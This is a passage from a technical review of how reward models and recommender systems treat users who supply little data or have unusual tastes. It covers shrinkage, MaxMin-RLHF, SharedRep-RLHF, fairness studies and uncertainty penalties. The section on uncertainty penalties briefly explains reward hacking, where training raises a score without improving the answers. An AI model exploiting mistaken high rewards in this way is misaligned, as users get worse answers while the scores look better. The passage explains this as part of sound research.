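
Everyone in the example is perfectly consistent, so the best $k$ for these ten people would be zero. But a developer usually sets one $k$, or its equivalent, for a whole population, so a person who never wavers gets the same $k$ as one who wavers constantly.

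The developer can avoid this loss by averaging the raw shares. Chance errors in the shares mostly cancel out when many people are averaged, but the errors from shrinkage don't, because they all point toward $m$ and are largest for people with the least data.

### Personalized reward models

Modern personalized reward models rarely use the shrinkage formula explicitly, but many work in much the same way. They learn a small set of reward functions that all users share, such as one for brevity and one for formality, and then estimate how much each user cares about each one.

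Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a common part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer, $V$ holds the shared reward functions, $\bar w$ holds the population's weights and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s departure from those weights. Training penalizes large departures. When there is a single number $p$ to estimate, minimizing $n(p-\bar y)^2 + k(p-m)^2$ gives exactly the shrinkage formula above. The first term measures misfit to the person's own data, and the second penalizes distance from the average. A person with few comparisons contributes little to the first term, so the penalty keeps their estimate near the average.

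The population's weights come from pooled comparisons, so the people who contribute the most comparisons have the most influence on the average that everyone else's estimates are moved toward.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to PRISM and Community Alignment. Removing every personal term from the fitted Community Alignment model changed its accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. The 200 people in that test had given a median of 225 comparisons each, so lack of data is not the obvious explanation. Removing the penalty on departures didn't improve accuracy.

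For users the model had not seen before, personal fitting with five comparisons from each user was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the population's reward alone, and with 50 comparisons it was still no more accurate.

The method can find strong personal differences. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences may be weaker, or may take a form their model can't represent. Average accuracy is also a poor test for rare tastes, because bad predictions for a handful of people among 200 would hardly change it.

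Other recent work finds gains, though they are modest on data from real people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's position among several shared preference styles and how uncertain that position is. On PRISM, its model predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary pooled reward model. Two of the older personalized methods it tested did slightly worse than the pooled model. The new model's lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had given only one comparison, which is when borrowing from other people's data should matter most.

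Some earlier claims for personalization were much stronger. LoRe, a personalized reward model from 2025, appeared to predict about 98% of PRISM choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that its code had formatted chosen and rejected answers differently, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%.

Lee and colleagues' model can also assign more uncertainty to a user with few comparisons than to one with many, even when the first user's choices are more consistent. It assigned an uncertainty of 0.75 to a PRISM user whose three comparisons all favored the same style, and 0.56 to another whose ten comparisons were spread over five styles.

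Uncertainty also affects how much the model learns from some comparisons. When the styles assigned to a person predict different gaps between two answers, Lee and colleagues divide the predicted gap by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the gap across those styles. With a variance of 4, a gap of 2 counts as 1.25. This is meant to make unclear cases change the shared styles less. People whom the model can't place clearly then have less influence over the styles it uses to describe everyone.

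### Latent types

Another approach sorts people into a few types and learns one reward function for each type. A person with little data is then treated as an average member of a type instead of an average member of the whole population, which helps if they were sorted into the right type.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, where each user labels only a few movements as good or bad. The method repeats two steps. It assigns each user to the type that best explains their labels, taking into account how common each type is assumed to be. It then retrains each type's reward on the users assigned to it.

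Sorting people into types can misplace a member of a rare type who has made few choices. Suppose 90% of people belong to a type that chooses A 70% of the time, and 10% to a type that chooses A 20% of the time. A woman of the rare type chooses B twice. The probability that a person belongs to the common type and makes these choices is $0.9 \times 0.3^2 = 0.081$, compared with $0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.064$ for the rare type, so the method assigns her to the common type and gives her a reward that favors A. A third choice of B would reverse the assignment. Sorting is less gradual than ordinary shrinkage because she gets all of one type's reward or all of the other's.

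A type with few members is also hard to learn. Kim and colleagues train each type's reward partly on outsiders' labels, which get a small weight. If that weight were 0.05 and a type had three members among 100 users, the 97 outsiders would have a combined weight of 4.85 against the members' 3. They acknowledge that too little weight on outsiders makes the rewards for small types overfit, while too much makes the types' rewards too similar. In their simulations, with sparse and noisy labels, the method served users better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user.

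### MaxMin-RLHF

Developers who want one chatbot for everyone face the same trade-off with groups. A separate reward model for a small group gives noisy estimates of that group's preferences, while a shared model pulls those estimates toward the majority's preferences.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model predicts a group's choices less accurately when that group is a small minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, the reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the model predicted 42% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

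They also proved a lower limit on the gap between the single reward's parameters $\phi$ and the parameters $\phi_u$ that suit group $u$:

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the features. Shrinking a group from half the data to 1% roughly doubles the limit. The gap comes from disagreement, so more data from the same mix of people doesn't remove it.

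Their remedy is to learn a reward $r_u$ for each group and then train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_u\, \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\}.$$

If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the method first sorts people into latent groups. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the chatbot in that group's favor. A group's size doesn't appear in the objective, so a group of ten can matter as much as a group of a thousand.

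The objective is hard to apply because comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores. No amount of comparison data can show which group is worst off without an assumption that puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

### When the worst-off group is also small

The size of the group returns through the back door, because its reward model has to be learned from its own comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use a known error bound to make this precise. If group $u$ has given $N_u$ comparisons, then with high probability

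$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{C_\delta}{N_u} + \lambda M^2},$$

where $\hat\theta_u$ are the estimated parameters of the group's reward and $\theta_u$ the true ones. The constant $C_\delta$ grows with the number of features and the desired confidence, and $\lambda M^2$ is a regularization term that can be made small. A group with a hundredth of the data then has an error limit about ten times as large.

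A repeat of a MaxMin experiment, in which a small language model continues movie reviews, showed the effect in practice. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell. MaxMin came close to parity between the groups only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the MaxMin objective but learns part of the reward from everybody. It writes each group's parameters as $\theta_u = F w_u$. The matrix $F$ holds $K$ shared features learned from all the comparisons, and $w_u$ holds the group's weights on them, which are never negative and add up to one. A small group then has to supply enough data to learn $K$ weights, where $K$ can be as low as 2, instead of a separate value for each of several hundred features. (The method also subtracts an amount for uncertainty,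 a device with its own effects on influence.)

Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for this method in which the size of the whole dataset, $N$, replaces $N_u$. Taken literally, the bound can't hold for very small groups, because it would imply an accurate reward even for a group that had given no comparisons, whose weights couldn't be learned from the data. Sharing does help, but it helps because there are fewer quantities to learn about each group.

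The experiments used three tasks with simulated preferences. In the movie-review task, the majority now wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mix of 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In a math task, both groups gave correctness a 20% weight, but otherwise the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted solutions that work through guiding questions. In a dialogue task, which appears only in the longer 2025 version by Mukherjee and colleagues, the minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority cared mostly about harmlessness.

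The table shows how often each method's answer suited the minority better than the answer of a MaxMin model trained on the groups' true preferences. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Math: MaxMin | Math: SharedRep | Dialogue: MaxMin | Dialogue: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
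| 5% | 25 | 26 | 5 | 25 | – | – |
| 10% | 28 | 32 | 11 | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| 15% | – | – | 31 | 25 | – | – |
| 20% | 24 | 31 | 32 | 23 | – | – |

Sharing helped small minorities on every task, but on the math task, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This is consistent with the trade-off, in which borrowing from the majority helps a group while its own data is too thin and hurts it once it has enough. The two groups wanted nearly opposite styles in the math task, so borrowing should do more harm there than in the review task, where both liked brevity.

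Some of the pattern is probably noise. MaxMin did much worse on math with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which sample size doesn't explain. The reward models were also versions of GPT-2, an old language model, and the experiments assumed that the developer knows each annotator's group.

The worst-off group and the smallest group can be different. In the dialogue task, the majority had the lower scores, so the MaxMin objective favored the majority. Sharing still lowered the majority's average score from −0.12 to −0.33 when the minority was 1% of the data, while the minority's rose from −0.04 to 0.02.

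### A simulation of preference averaging

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. One group liked concise answers, one liked detailed answers and one liked technical, formal answers. The researchers compared a single reward model with three models trained on clusters of similar raters.

| Group, as labeled in the study | One reward model | Separate models |
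|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majority preferences dominate.

The simulation can't support that conclusion, because the groups were equal in size, with 20 raters each. The "majority" was the group that the pooled model served best, and after separation it was the worst served. The pooled model is also a weak baseline. It scored 46.9%, worse than a coin flip, so almost any working method would have improved on it. And the test used only a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group and a standard error of more than 5 points on each figure, so a gap of 9.6 points could easily be chance.

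This supports only the narrower point that one reward can fail everybody when people want incompatible things, even if no group is small. Whether small groups fare worse is a separate question, which Chakraborty and colleagues tested more directly by varying the groups' sizes.

The label "minority" also needs care in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025), where it means users of an emotional-support service who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time. These users accounted for 18.6% of conversations. They were harder to please, but like the majority they rated emotional responses above practical ones.

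### Is a guess from the average better than silence?

Shrinkage can seem disrespectful because the system replaces most of what a person says she wants with what other people want. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that training on aggregated preferences serves an "average user" who represents no real person. She argues that it imposes dominant norms on everyone else and fails to respect people's autonomy to define their own values.

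When someone has given a system no preference data, it has little besides the average to go on. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, the population's reward was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than a general-purpose reward model, even for people it had never seen. When someone has given a little data, ignoring the average can make the service worse by that person's own standards, as the test with five comparisons shows. With so little personal data, personalization can't be assumed to help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, which is how Gârbacea describes it. Many of the personalized systems she recommends also use data from similar users, so they involve shrinkage too.

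An estimate can be far off and still lead to the right choice. The estimate for the woman who prefers brief answers 90% of the time is only 58%, but a chatbot that picks the more likely option will still give her brief answers.

Assuming that a person is close to average does harm when their preference is the opposite of the average one. Suppose people prefer brief answers 70% of the time on average, and one man does so only 10% of the time. After five comparisons his estimate is also about 58%, so the chatbot keeps giving him brief answers. If it ignored the average and chose a length at random, he would get a detailed answer half the time. With $k = 20$, he would typically need 11 comparisons before the estimate fell below 50%, and until then a random choice would serve him better.

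The complaint is stronger when the estimate helps set a reward used for everyone. Filling in the average for someone who gave no comparisons has the same effect on the overall mean as leaving that person out. Moving the estimate partway toward the average for someone who gave five comparisons treats them as having mostly abstained, though they did not. The accuracy argument doesn't apply here, because the developer can average the raw shares without predicting each person well. A low-activity user can therefore reasonably accept shrinkage in the answers they receive but object to it in the shared reward.

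A system that serves individuals can also ask them what they prefer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method that learns which preferences tend to go together, such as a taste for detailed explanations and a taste for worked examples. It then asks a new user a few well-chosen questions and predicts their other preferences. Its predictions matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which also needed more questions. The method still guesses the preferences it doesn't ask about from other people's, so someone with an unusual combination of tastes needs a way to correct those guesses.

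## What recommender systems show about low-activity and atypical users

A recommender system picks films, songs or products that a person is likely to want. Most use collaborative filtering, a method from the early 1990s that predicts one person's tastes from other people's choices. Some users have always supplied thousands of choices and others only a handful, so recommenders provide the longest record of what happens when a system learns preferences from unequal amounts of data.

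### How active users shape other people's recommendations

The simplest kind of collaborative filtering predicts whether a woman will like a wine by finding her "neighbors", people whose past ratings resemble hers, and averaging their ratings of that wine. People who never rated the wine can't contribute to the prediction.

*A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) measures this kind of influence among wine drinkers. Professional critics averaged an influence score of 5.54 and amateurs 0.47, mainly because the critics had rated many more wines. The critic Jeff Leve would have been the most useful neighbor if everyone had rated every wine, but he had rated only 40% of them. The magazine *Decanter* had rated the most wines and would have had the most influence.

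Larger systems usually learn a list of numbers $x_u$ for each person and $y_i$ for each item, and use $x_u^\top y_i$ to predict how much the person will like the item. Everyone shares the same item lists. Every recorded choice adds a term to the loss, so people who make more choices have more influence on the item lists, as they do on a pooled reward model.

In *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each user's data influenced a neural recommender during one pass through the data. Active users generally had more influence. Some of that influence affects only the user's own recommendations, so the measurement overstates how much active users affect other people's.

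Users differ greatly in how much data they supply, even without a few extreme users. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) splits the users of three standard datasets at the median level of activity. The less active half supplied 21% to 25% of the interactions.

### Weighting by confidence

Shops and streaming services mostly record what people do instead of asking for ratings. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, introduced a way to weight such records that became a standard method. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times person $u$ played item $i$. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if they played it at all and 0 if they didn't, and the confidence in that preference is

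$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast confidence grows. The system then minimizes

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,\big(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\Big).$$

The reasoning is that a single play may be an accident, but a hundred are not. With $\alpha = 40$, one play gets a weight of 41 and a hundred plays get 4,001. Hu and colleagues also proposed a logarithmic version, $1 + \alpha \log(1 + r_{ui}/\epsilon)$, which grows more slowly. With $\epsilon = 1$, the weights become 29 and 186.

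High confidence is appropriate for inferring what a frequent listener likes. But the same weights also determine the item lists that everyone shares, so listeners with high-confidence data have more influence over what other people hear. Under the first formula, a fan who played an artist a hundred times has about 98 times as much weight in that artist's list as someone who played the artist once. The penalty $\lambda$ also has more effect on people with little evidence, which is a form of shrinkage.

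The 1 in the formula limits the inequality by giving some weight to every item a person has never played, but the model treats each of those items as something the person doesn't want. Suppose a catalog has 10,000 songs. A light listener who has played five songs once each has a total weight of 10,200, and a heavy listener with 500 plays has 30,000, only about three times as much. But 98% of the light listener's weight comes from songs she has never played, and she has probably never heard of most of them.

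### Whether less active people get worse recommendations

*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the most active 5% of Amazon reviewers with the other 95%, across three product categories and four algorithms. For each reviewer, the system ranked purchases held out for testing together with 100 random products the reviewer had never bought.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the ten top-ranked products that the person had bought with the share of their held-out purchases that appeared in the top ten. In all twelve combinations of category and algorithm, the active group's score was between 2.2 and 3.1 times that of everyone else.

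Li and colleagues then re-ranked the recommendations by picking the products with the highest predicted scores while limiting the difference in average F1 between the two groups. The table gives F1 in percent, before and after re-ranking, for a neural recommender called NeuMF.

| Category | Most active 5% | Other 95% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 29.1 → 17.9 | 10.9 → 13.4 | 12.4 → 13.8 |
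| Grocery | 36.0 → 20.8 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 14.5 → 15.5 |
| Health | 31.8 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 12.5 | 12.2 → 13.0 |

The gap in Grocery fell from 23.5 points to 5.8. The overall score rose because the people who gained greatly outnumbered those who lost. It rose in ten of the twelve combinations and stayed the same in the other two.

Much of the original gap probably comes from the measure. If a person has $m$ held-out purchases and $h$ of them appear in the top ten, F1 works out to

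$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{10+m}.$$

The score for a customer with one held-out purchase can be at most 18%, even if the system ranks that purchase first, while the maximum for a customer with four is 57%. The researchers held out a tenth of the data, and the average Grocery customer had about ten purchases, so many customers had only one to find. The most active 5% typically had three or more. If the system found 60% of everyone's held-out purchases, the average score would be 11% for customers with one and 34% for customers with four. That gap is close to the one in the table, even though the system would be serving both groups equally well.

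A second measure, NDCG, is higher when the system ranks held-out purchases nearer the top, and its maximum is 100% for everyone. On Grocery, NeuMF scored 68% for active people and 36% for the rest. NDCG also tends to rise with the number of held-out purchases, but less steeply than the first measure, so the gap probably reflects some real difference in service.

A shop would probably achieve less with the re-ranking than the table suggests. Computing a person's F1 requires knowing what they went on to buy, so the shop would have to estimate it.

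*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) also found that active users generally got better recommendations, across eight datasets and four algorithms. Re-ranking to help less active users again raised average accuracy, but it gave suppliers of less popular items less exposure.

The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm. *The Unfairness of Active Users and Popularity Bias in Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (Rahmani, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2022) compared systems that suggest places to visit. On check-ins from the app Gowalla, the most accurate system, LORE, had an NDCG of 0.050 but served four groups of users with different activity levels very unevenly. VAECF had an NDCG of 0.045 and served them much more evenly. Both systems used the same data, so unequal data alone can't explain LORE's large gap.

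These measurements are several years old and mostly concern older algorithms, so they are weak evidence about today's recommenders. Whether the gap is unfair also depends on how fairness is defined. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) defines recommendations as fair to two people when their quality differs by no more than the distance between the two people's profiles, so similar people must get similarly good recommendations. By this definition, a gap between someone with 5 purchases and someone with 500 isn't automatically unfair. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) proposes a measure that uses both user similarity and recommendation quality, because each earlier measure omits one of them.

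### Better service with less influence

Liu and colleagues tested whose data improves recommendations for other users, which is closer to measuring influence than most recommender research comes. They divided users into four groups by activity and by whether they preferred popular or niche items. They trained a recommender on a random fifth of all users, added users from one group, and measured how much the recommendations for the original fifth improved.

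Active people with niche tastes helped recommendations the most on all three datasets. For recommendations to niche users, they ranked first on two datasets and second on the third. Less active people with mainstream tastes often helped the least.

The test added equal numbers of people from each group, but active niche users had three to four times as many interactions each as less active niche users, so they added more data. They had only 3% to 19% more interactions than active mainstream users and still helped more, so unusual tastes seem to make data more useful, possibly because a system already has plenty of evidence about popular items.

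Liu and colleagues gave active niche users the most weight in training. This weighting made the recommender less biased toward popular items and could also raise average accuracy. But it gave more weight to people who already supplied a large share of the data.

Some methods compensate for sparse data by borrowing from other people's choices. Han and colleagues move the list of numbers representing each less active user closer to those of similar active users. Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, add invented interactions to the records of poorly served users, choosing items that a second recommender predicts they would like. Both teams report better recommendations than earlier methods. But a person doesn't gain influence in proportion to the number of invented interactions, because these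 come partly from patterns in other people's choices and would change only partly if the person's own tastes were different.

As with shrinkage, less active customers give up some influence in return for better service.

### Unusual tastes with equal activity

Activity and taste are easy to confuse in ordinary data, but users with atypical tastes can also be active. In all three of Liu and colleagues' datasets, more users were both active and had niche tastes than would be expected by chance.

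The best test of how algorithms treat unusual taste keeps activity equal across users. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, used two datasets in which everyone had rated every item. In one, 2,513 people rated portraits of faces, and in the other, 14,116 people rated 100 jokes. The researchers trained five algorithms on part of each person's ratings and checked how often each algorithm ranked two new items in the same order as that person. This is much like testing a reward model on comparisons, and random guessing would be right half the time.

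On the face dataset, one algorithm was right 69% of the time on average, but 80% of the time for the best-served 1% of people and 41% for the worst-served 1%. All five algorithms did worse than guessing for the worst-served 1% on both datasets.

Picking out the lowest scorers exaggerates how badly the algorithms serve them, because some of those people were just unlucky in the test. But luck doesn't explain the overall pattern. Analytis and Hager measured the average correlation between each person's ratings and everyone else's, and how much that correlation varied from one other person to the next. Together, these two measures explained 72% to 86% of the variation in accuracy between people for the faces, and 64% to 86% for the jokes.

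The second number shows that disagreeing with most people is less of a problem for someone who agrees strongly with a few, because that person still has useful neighbors. The worst-served people disagreed with nearly everyone to a similar degree.

Analytis and Hager also used MovieLens, a set of film ratings in which activity does vary. There, the two taste numbers explained 54% of the variation for one algorithm but only 12% for another. For all five algorithms, they still explained more than six other features combined, including the number of ratings.

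Recommender systems therefore serve atypical users worse even when those users are as active as others, and collecting more ratings from everyone would not necessarily fix this. Similarly, Chakraborty and colleagues found that collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people doesn't remove a shared reward model's error for a minority.

Other results are less consistent. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reports that on the music service Last.fm, people with very unusual tastes also got good recommendations, while people with moderately unusual tastes got worse ones. A listener who plays one obscure genre may be easy to predict. "Atypical" can mean liking unpopular items or disagreeing with other people about the same items, and the tests with faces and jokes involved only disagreement.

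### Small groups and the choice of test

Demographic studies differ from studies of atypical users because women or older people can be a minority of users without having unusual tastes. Ungruh (2025) notes that women make up about 31% of users in one popular music dataset and 28% in a version of MovieLens.

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found that recommendation accuracy differed between demographic groups on two datasets, but the larger group didn't always get the better recommendations. On MovieLens, men rated more films than women and got more accurate recommendations, and their advantage remained after the study adjusted for the number of ratings. The 2021 study of demographic bias also found worse recommendations for women and older people, although the strongest predictor of recommendation quality was how much people used the service.

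The choice of test can reverse gaps in measured recommendation quality between groups of users. On ordinary tests, systems score higher when they recommend popular items, because most of the held-out choices are popular. The largest and most active groups have the most influence on what is popular, so these tests favor them. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, repeated their evaluation with a method that corrects for the advantage of popular items. Several of the smaller groups, especially some age groups, then scored substantially higher than the larger ones. They left open which test better matches people's experience.

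### What carries over to reward learning

In both recommender systems and reward models, active people shape the shared parameters more, and average accuracy can hide poor service to some people. In the ten-person example, a reward model that always prefers A predicts 200 of the 230 comparisons correctly, or 87%, but it is right about only four of the ten people. A developer can detect this by calculating accuracy for each person before averaging. Per-person accuracy doesn't have the distortion found in F1, because a reward model can reach 100% accuracy for a person with any number of comparisons.

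The gap in service between active and less active people carries over much less to a chatbot trained on one shared reward. A recommender uses each customer's own history to serve that customer, so people who supply more data can expect better predictions. The chatbot follows the same policy for everyone, however many comparisons they gave.

Under a shared reward, less active people lose influence over the policy. In the ten-person example, a recommender could suggest A to four people and B to six, and the 200 comparisons for A needn't affect what the other six receive. A shared reward has to score either A or B higher, so everyone can end up with the active minority's choice. Extra influence for active people is therefore more dangerous in a shared reward than in a recommender, where it may even improve other people's recommendations. Personalized reward models are closer to recommenders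 in this respect.

### When poor service leads to less data

Unequal data could also sustain itself. If people who get poor service use a system less or leave, they supply less data, and the system learns even less about what they want.

Suppose a service has 800 typical and 200 atypical users who each give one comparison a month. Each month, 2% of the typical users and 5% of the atypical users leave, and nobody joins. After two years, about 493 typical and 58 atypical users remain. The atypical users' share of new comparisons has fallen from 20% to 11%, even though each remaining user still gives one comparison a month.

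If typical users rate their satisfaction at 80 out of 100 and atypical users at 50, the average rises from 74 to 77 over the two years without anyone's service improving, because fewer of the dissatisfied users are counted. The developer may see this rise as progress.

Little direct evidence supports this loop. Baidya and colleagues say that poorly served users will eventually lose interest in a platform, but they don't measure whether this happens. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists lower retention among the harms of favoring popular items. The 2021 demographic study raises the possibility that bad recommendations cause low usage, instead of the other way around, but doesn't test it.

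A related feedback loop has better support, though the evidence comes from simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that learn from choices their own earlier recommendations had affected. The simulated users' behavior became more alike, but the users were no better off. This loop can occur even if no one leaves. A person who sees only popular films will mostly watch popular films, so the system then has less evidence of their other tastes.

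Poor recommendations may drive users away, which leaves the system with less data about them and keeps its recommendations poor. A platform could test this by giving a random half of its poorly served users better recommendations and recording whether they stay longer and supply more data. Without such an experiment, a correlation between activity and recommendation quality can't show which causes the other. Some people respond to poor recommendations by complaining, which gives the system more data about them.

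For chatbots, the loop depends on where the comparisons come from. Paid annotators judge the answers they are assigned, whether or not they would use the product, so the data they produce doesn't change when a disappointed customer leaves. Feedback from ordinary users is more exposed to the loop, because people who stop using a chatbot also stop telling its developer which answers they prefer.

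## Uncertainty penalties: when an unsure score is lowered

A reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, on questions that few people have asked. Those scores are partly guesses, and some developers lower a score when it is uncertain. The simplest uncertainty penalty is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty of the score and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty attaches to answers and not to people. A low-activity user who likes answers that others have often compared loses nothing, while a very active user with a taste for rarely compared answers can lose a lot.

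### Why developers subtract

Training a chatbot to maximize a reward favors answers with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, so that each would win half of its comparisons with some standard answer. If each is compared 16 times, the luckiest will win about 80% of its comparisons. With 400 comparisons each, that falls to about 56%. A chatbot that learns to give the top-scoring answer therefore learns to give the luckiest one, and the less data there is, the more that answer's score overstates its quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving the answers.

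The most common way to estimate $u$ is a reward ensemble. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points, and measures how far their scores differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models identically, and the models gave widely different scores to the same plain, correct answer about who created Superman.

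Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ways of combining an ensemble from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of a score with a worse one, but who pays for departing from it. The score that survives is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

This score is close to the ensemble's average when $\tau$ is large and approaches the lowest score any member gives when $\tau$ is small. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\tau$ to set the penalty for drifting from the old chatbot, so a developer who lowers $\tau$ to optimize harder should also subtract more for uncertainty.

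The normal approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64. At $\tau = 0.1$ the approximation gives −2.6, far below the lowest score in the ensemble, while the exact formula gives −0.84.

### How much penalties help

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often training made a chatbot worse than it was at the start. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward, they trained 80 chatbots in the ordinary way and 80 with a variance-aware method. This method penalizes changes to an answer's probability more heavily when the variance of that answer's score is high, but it doesn't lower the score itself.

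In all seven combinations, the variance-aware chatbots were less likely to end up worse. For GPT-2 with a reward ensemble, the risk fell from 29% to 5%. With other models, the largest drop was from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 29% to 24%. Average reward stayed the same.

In six of the combinations, the variance came from predicted disagreement rather than scarce data. A language model simulated a diverse population and gave each text a range of scores, with instructions to widen the range where people would disagree strongly. The midpoint of that range served as the "true" reward. These six tests therefore show that caution about predicted disagreement stabilizes training when the midpoint is by definition the right target.

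In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty of the form above. Their reward model gives each answer a range of plausible scores, and $u$ is the average overlap between that range and the ranges of other answers. They retrained a small chatbot and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With a standard reward model, the chatbot's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 training steps and then fell. With the penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. Setting $c$ to zero removed most of the advantage, so the penalty seems to be responsible. Setting $c$ five times too high stopped the chatbot from learning a stable way to answer.

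An ensemble with a variance penalty reached 47.8%, slightly less than the standard reward model, so the benefit depends on how well $u$ is estimated. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several estimation methods and concludes that the size of the reward model and the model it is trained from matter most.

### When the data are scarce

Suppose each score estimates, from 0 to 1, an answer's chance of beating a standard answer, and a developer subtracts $1/\sqrt n$, or about two standard errors, from a score based on $n$ comparisons.

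| Answer | Estimated score | Comparisons | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.60 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Rarely compared | 0.65 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The rarely compared answer loses even though the odds are about two to one that it is better, judging by the comparisons alone. With 16 comparisons, it would need a score above 0.80 to win. The people who supplied those comparisons could like it a good deal more than they do without changing what the chatbot learns to say.

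Whether lowering an unsure score is a reasonable precaution depends on what happens if the guess is wrong. When a question is about mixing medicines, a developer may sensibly prefer a well-tested answer. For a joke or the layout of a recipe, an occasional bad result does little harm, and the penalty mostly keeps the chatbot from giving people something they would probably like.

Small groups can face large penalties. If the penalty were proportional to Mukherjee and colleagues' error bound, a group with a hundredth as much data as another would face a penalty about ten times as large.

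A penalty changes the chatbot's choice only if it differs between answers to the same question. In the ten-person example, A and B appear in the same 230 comparisons. A penalty based on the number of comparisons lowers both scores equally, so A still wins, and the low-activity majority loses with or without the penalty.

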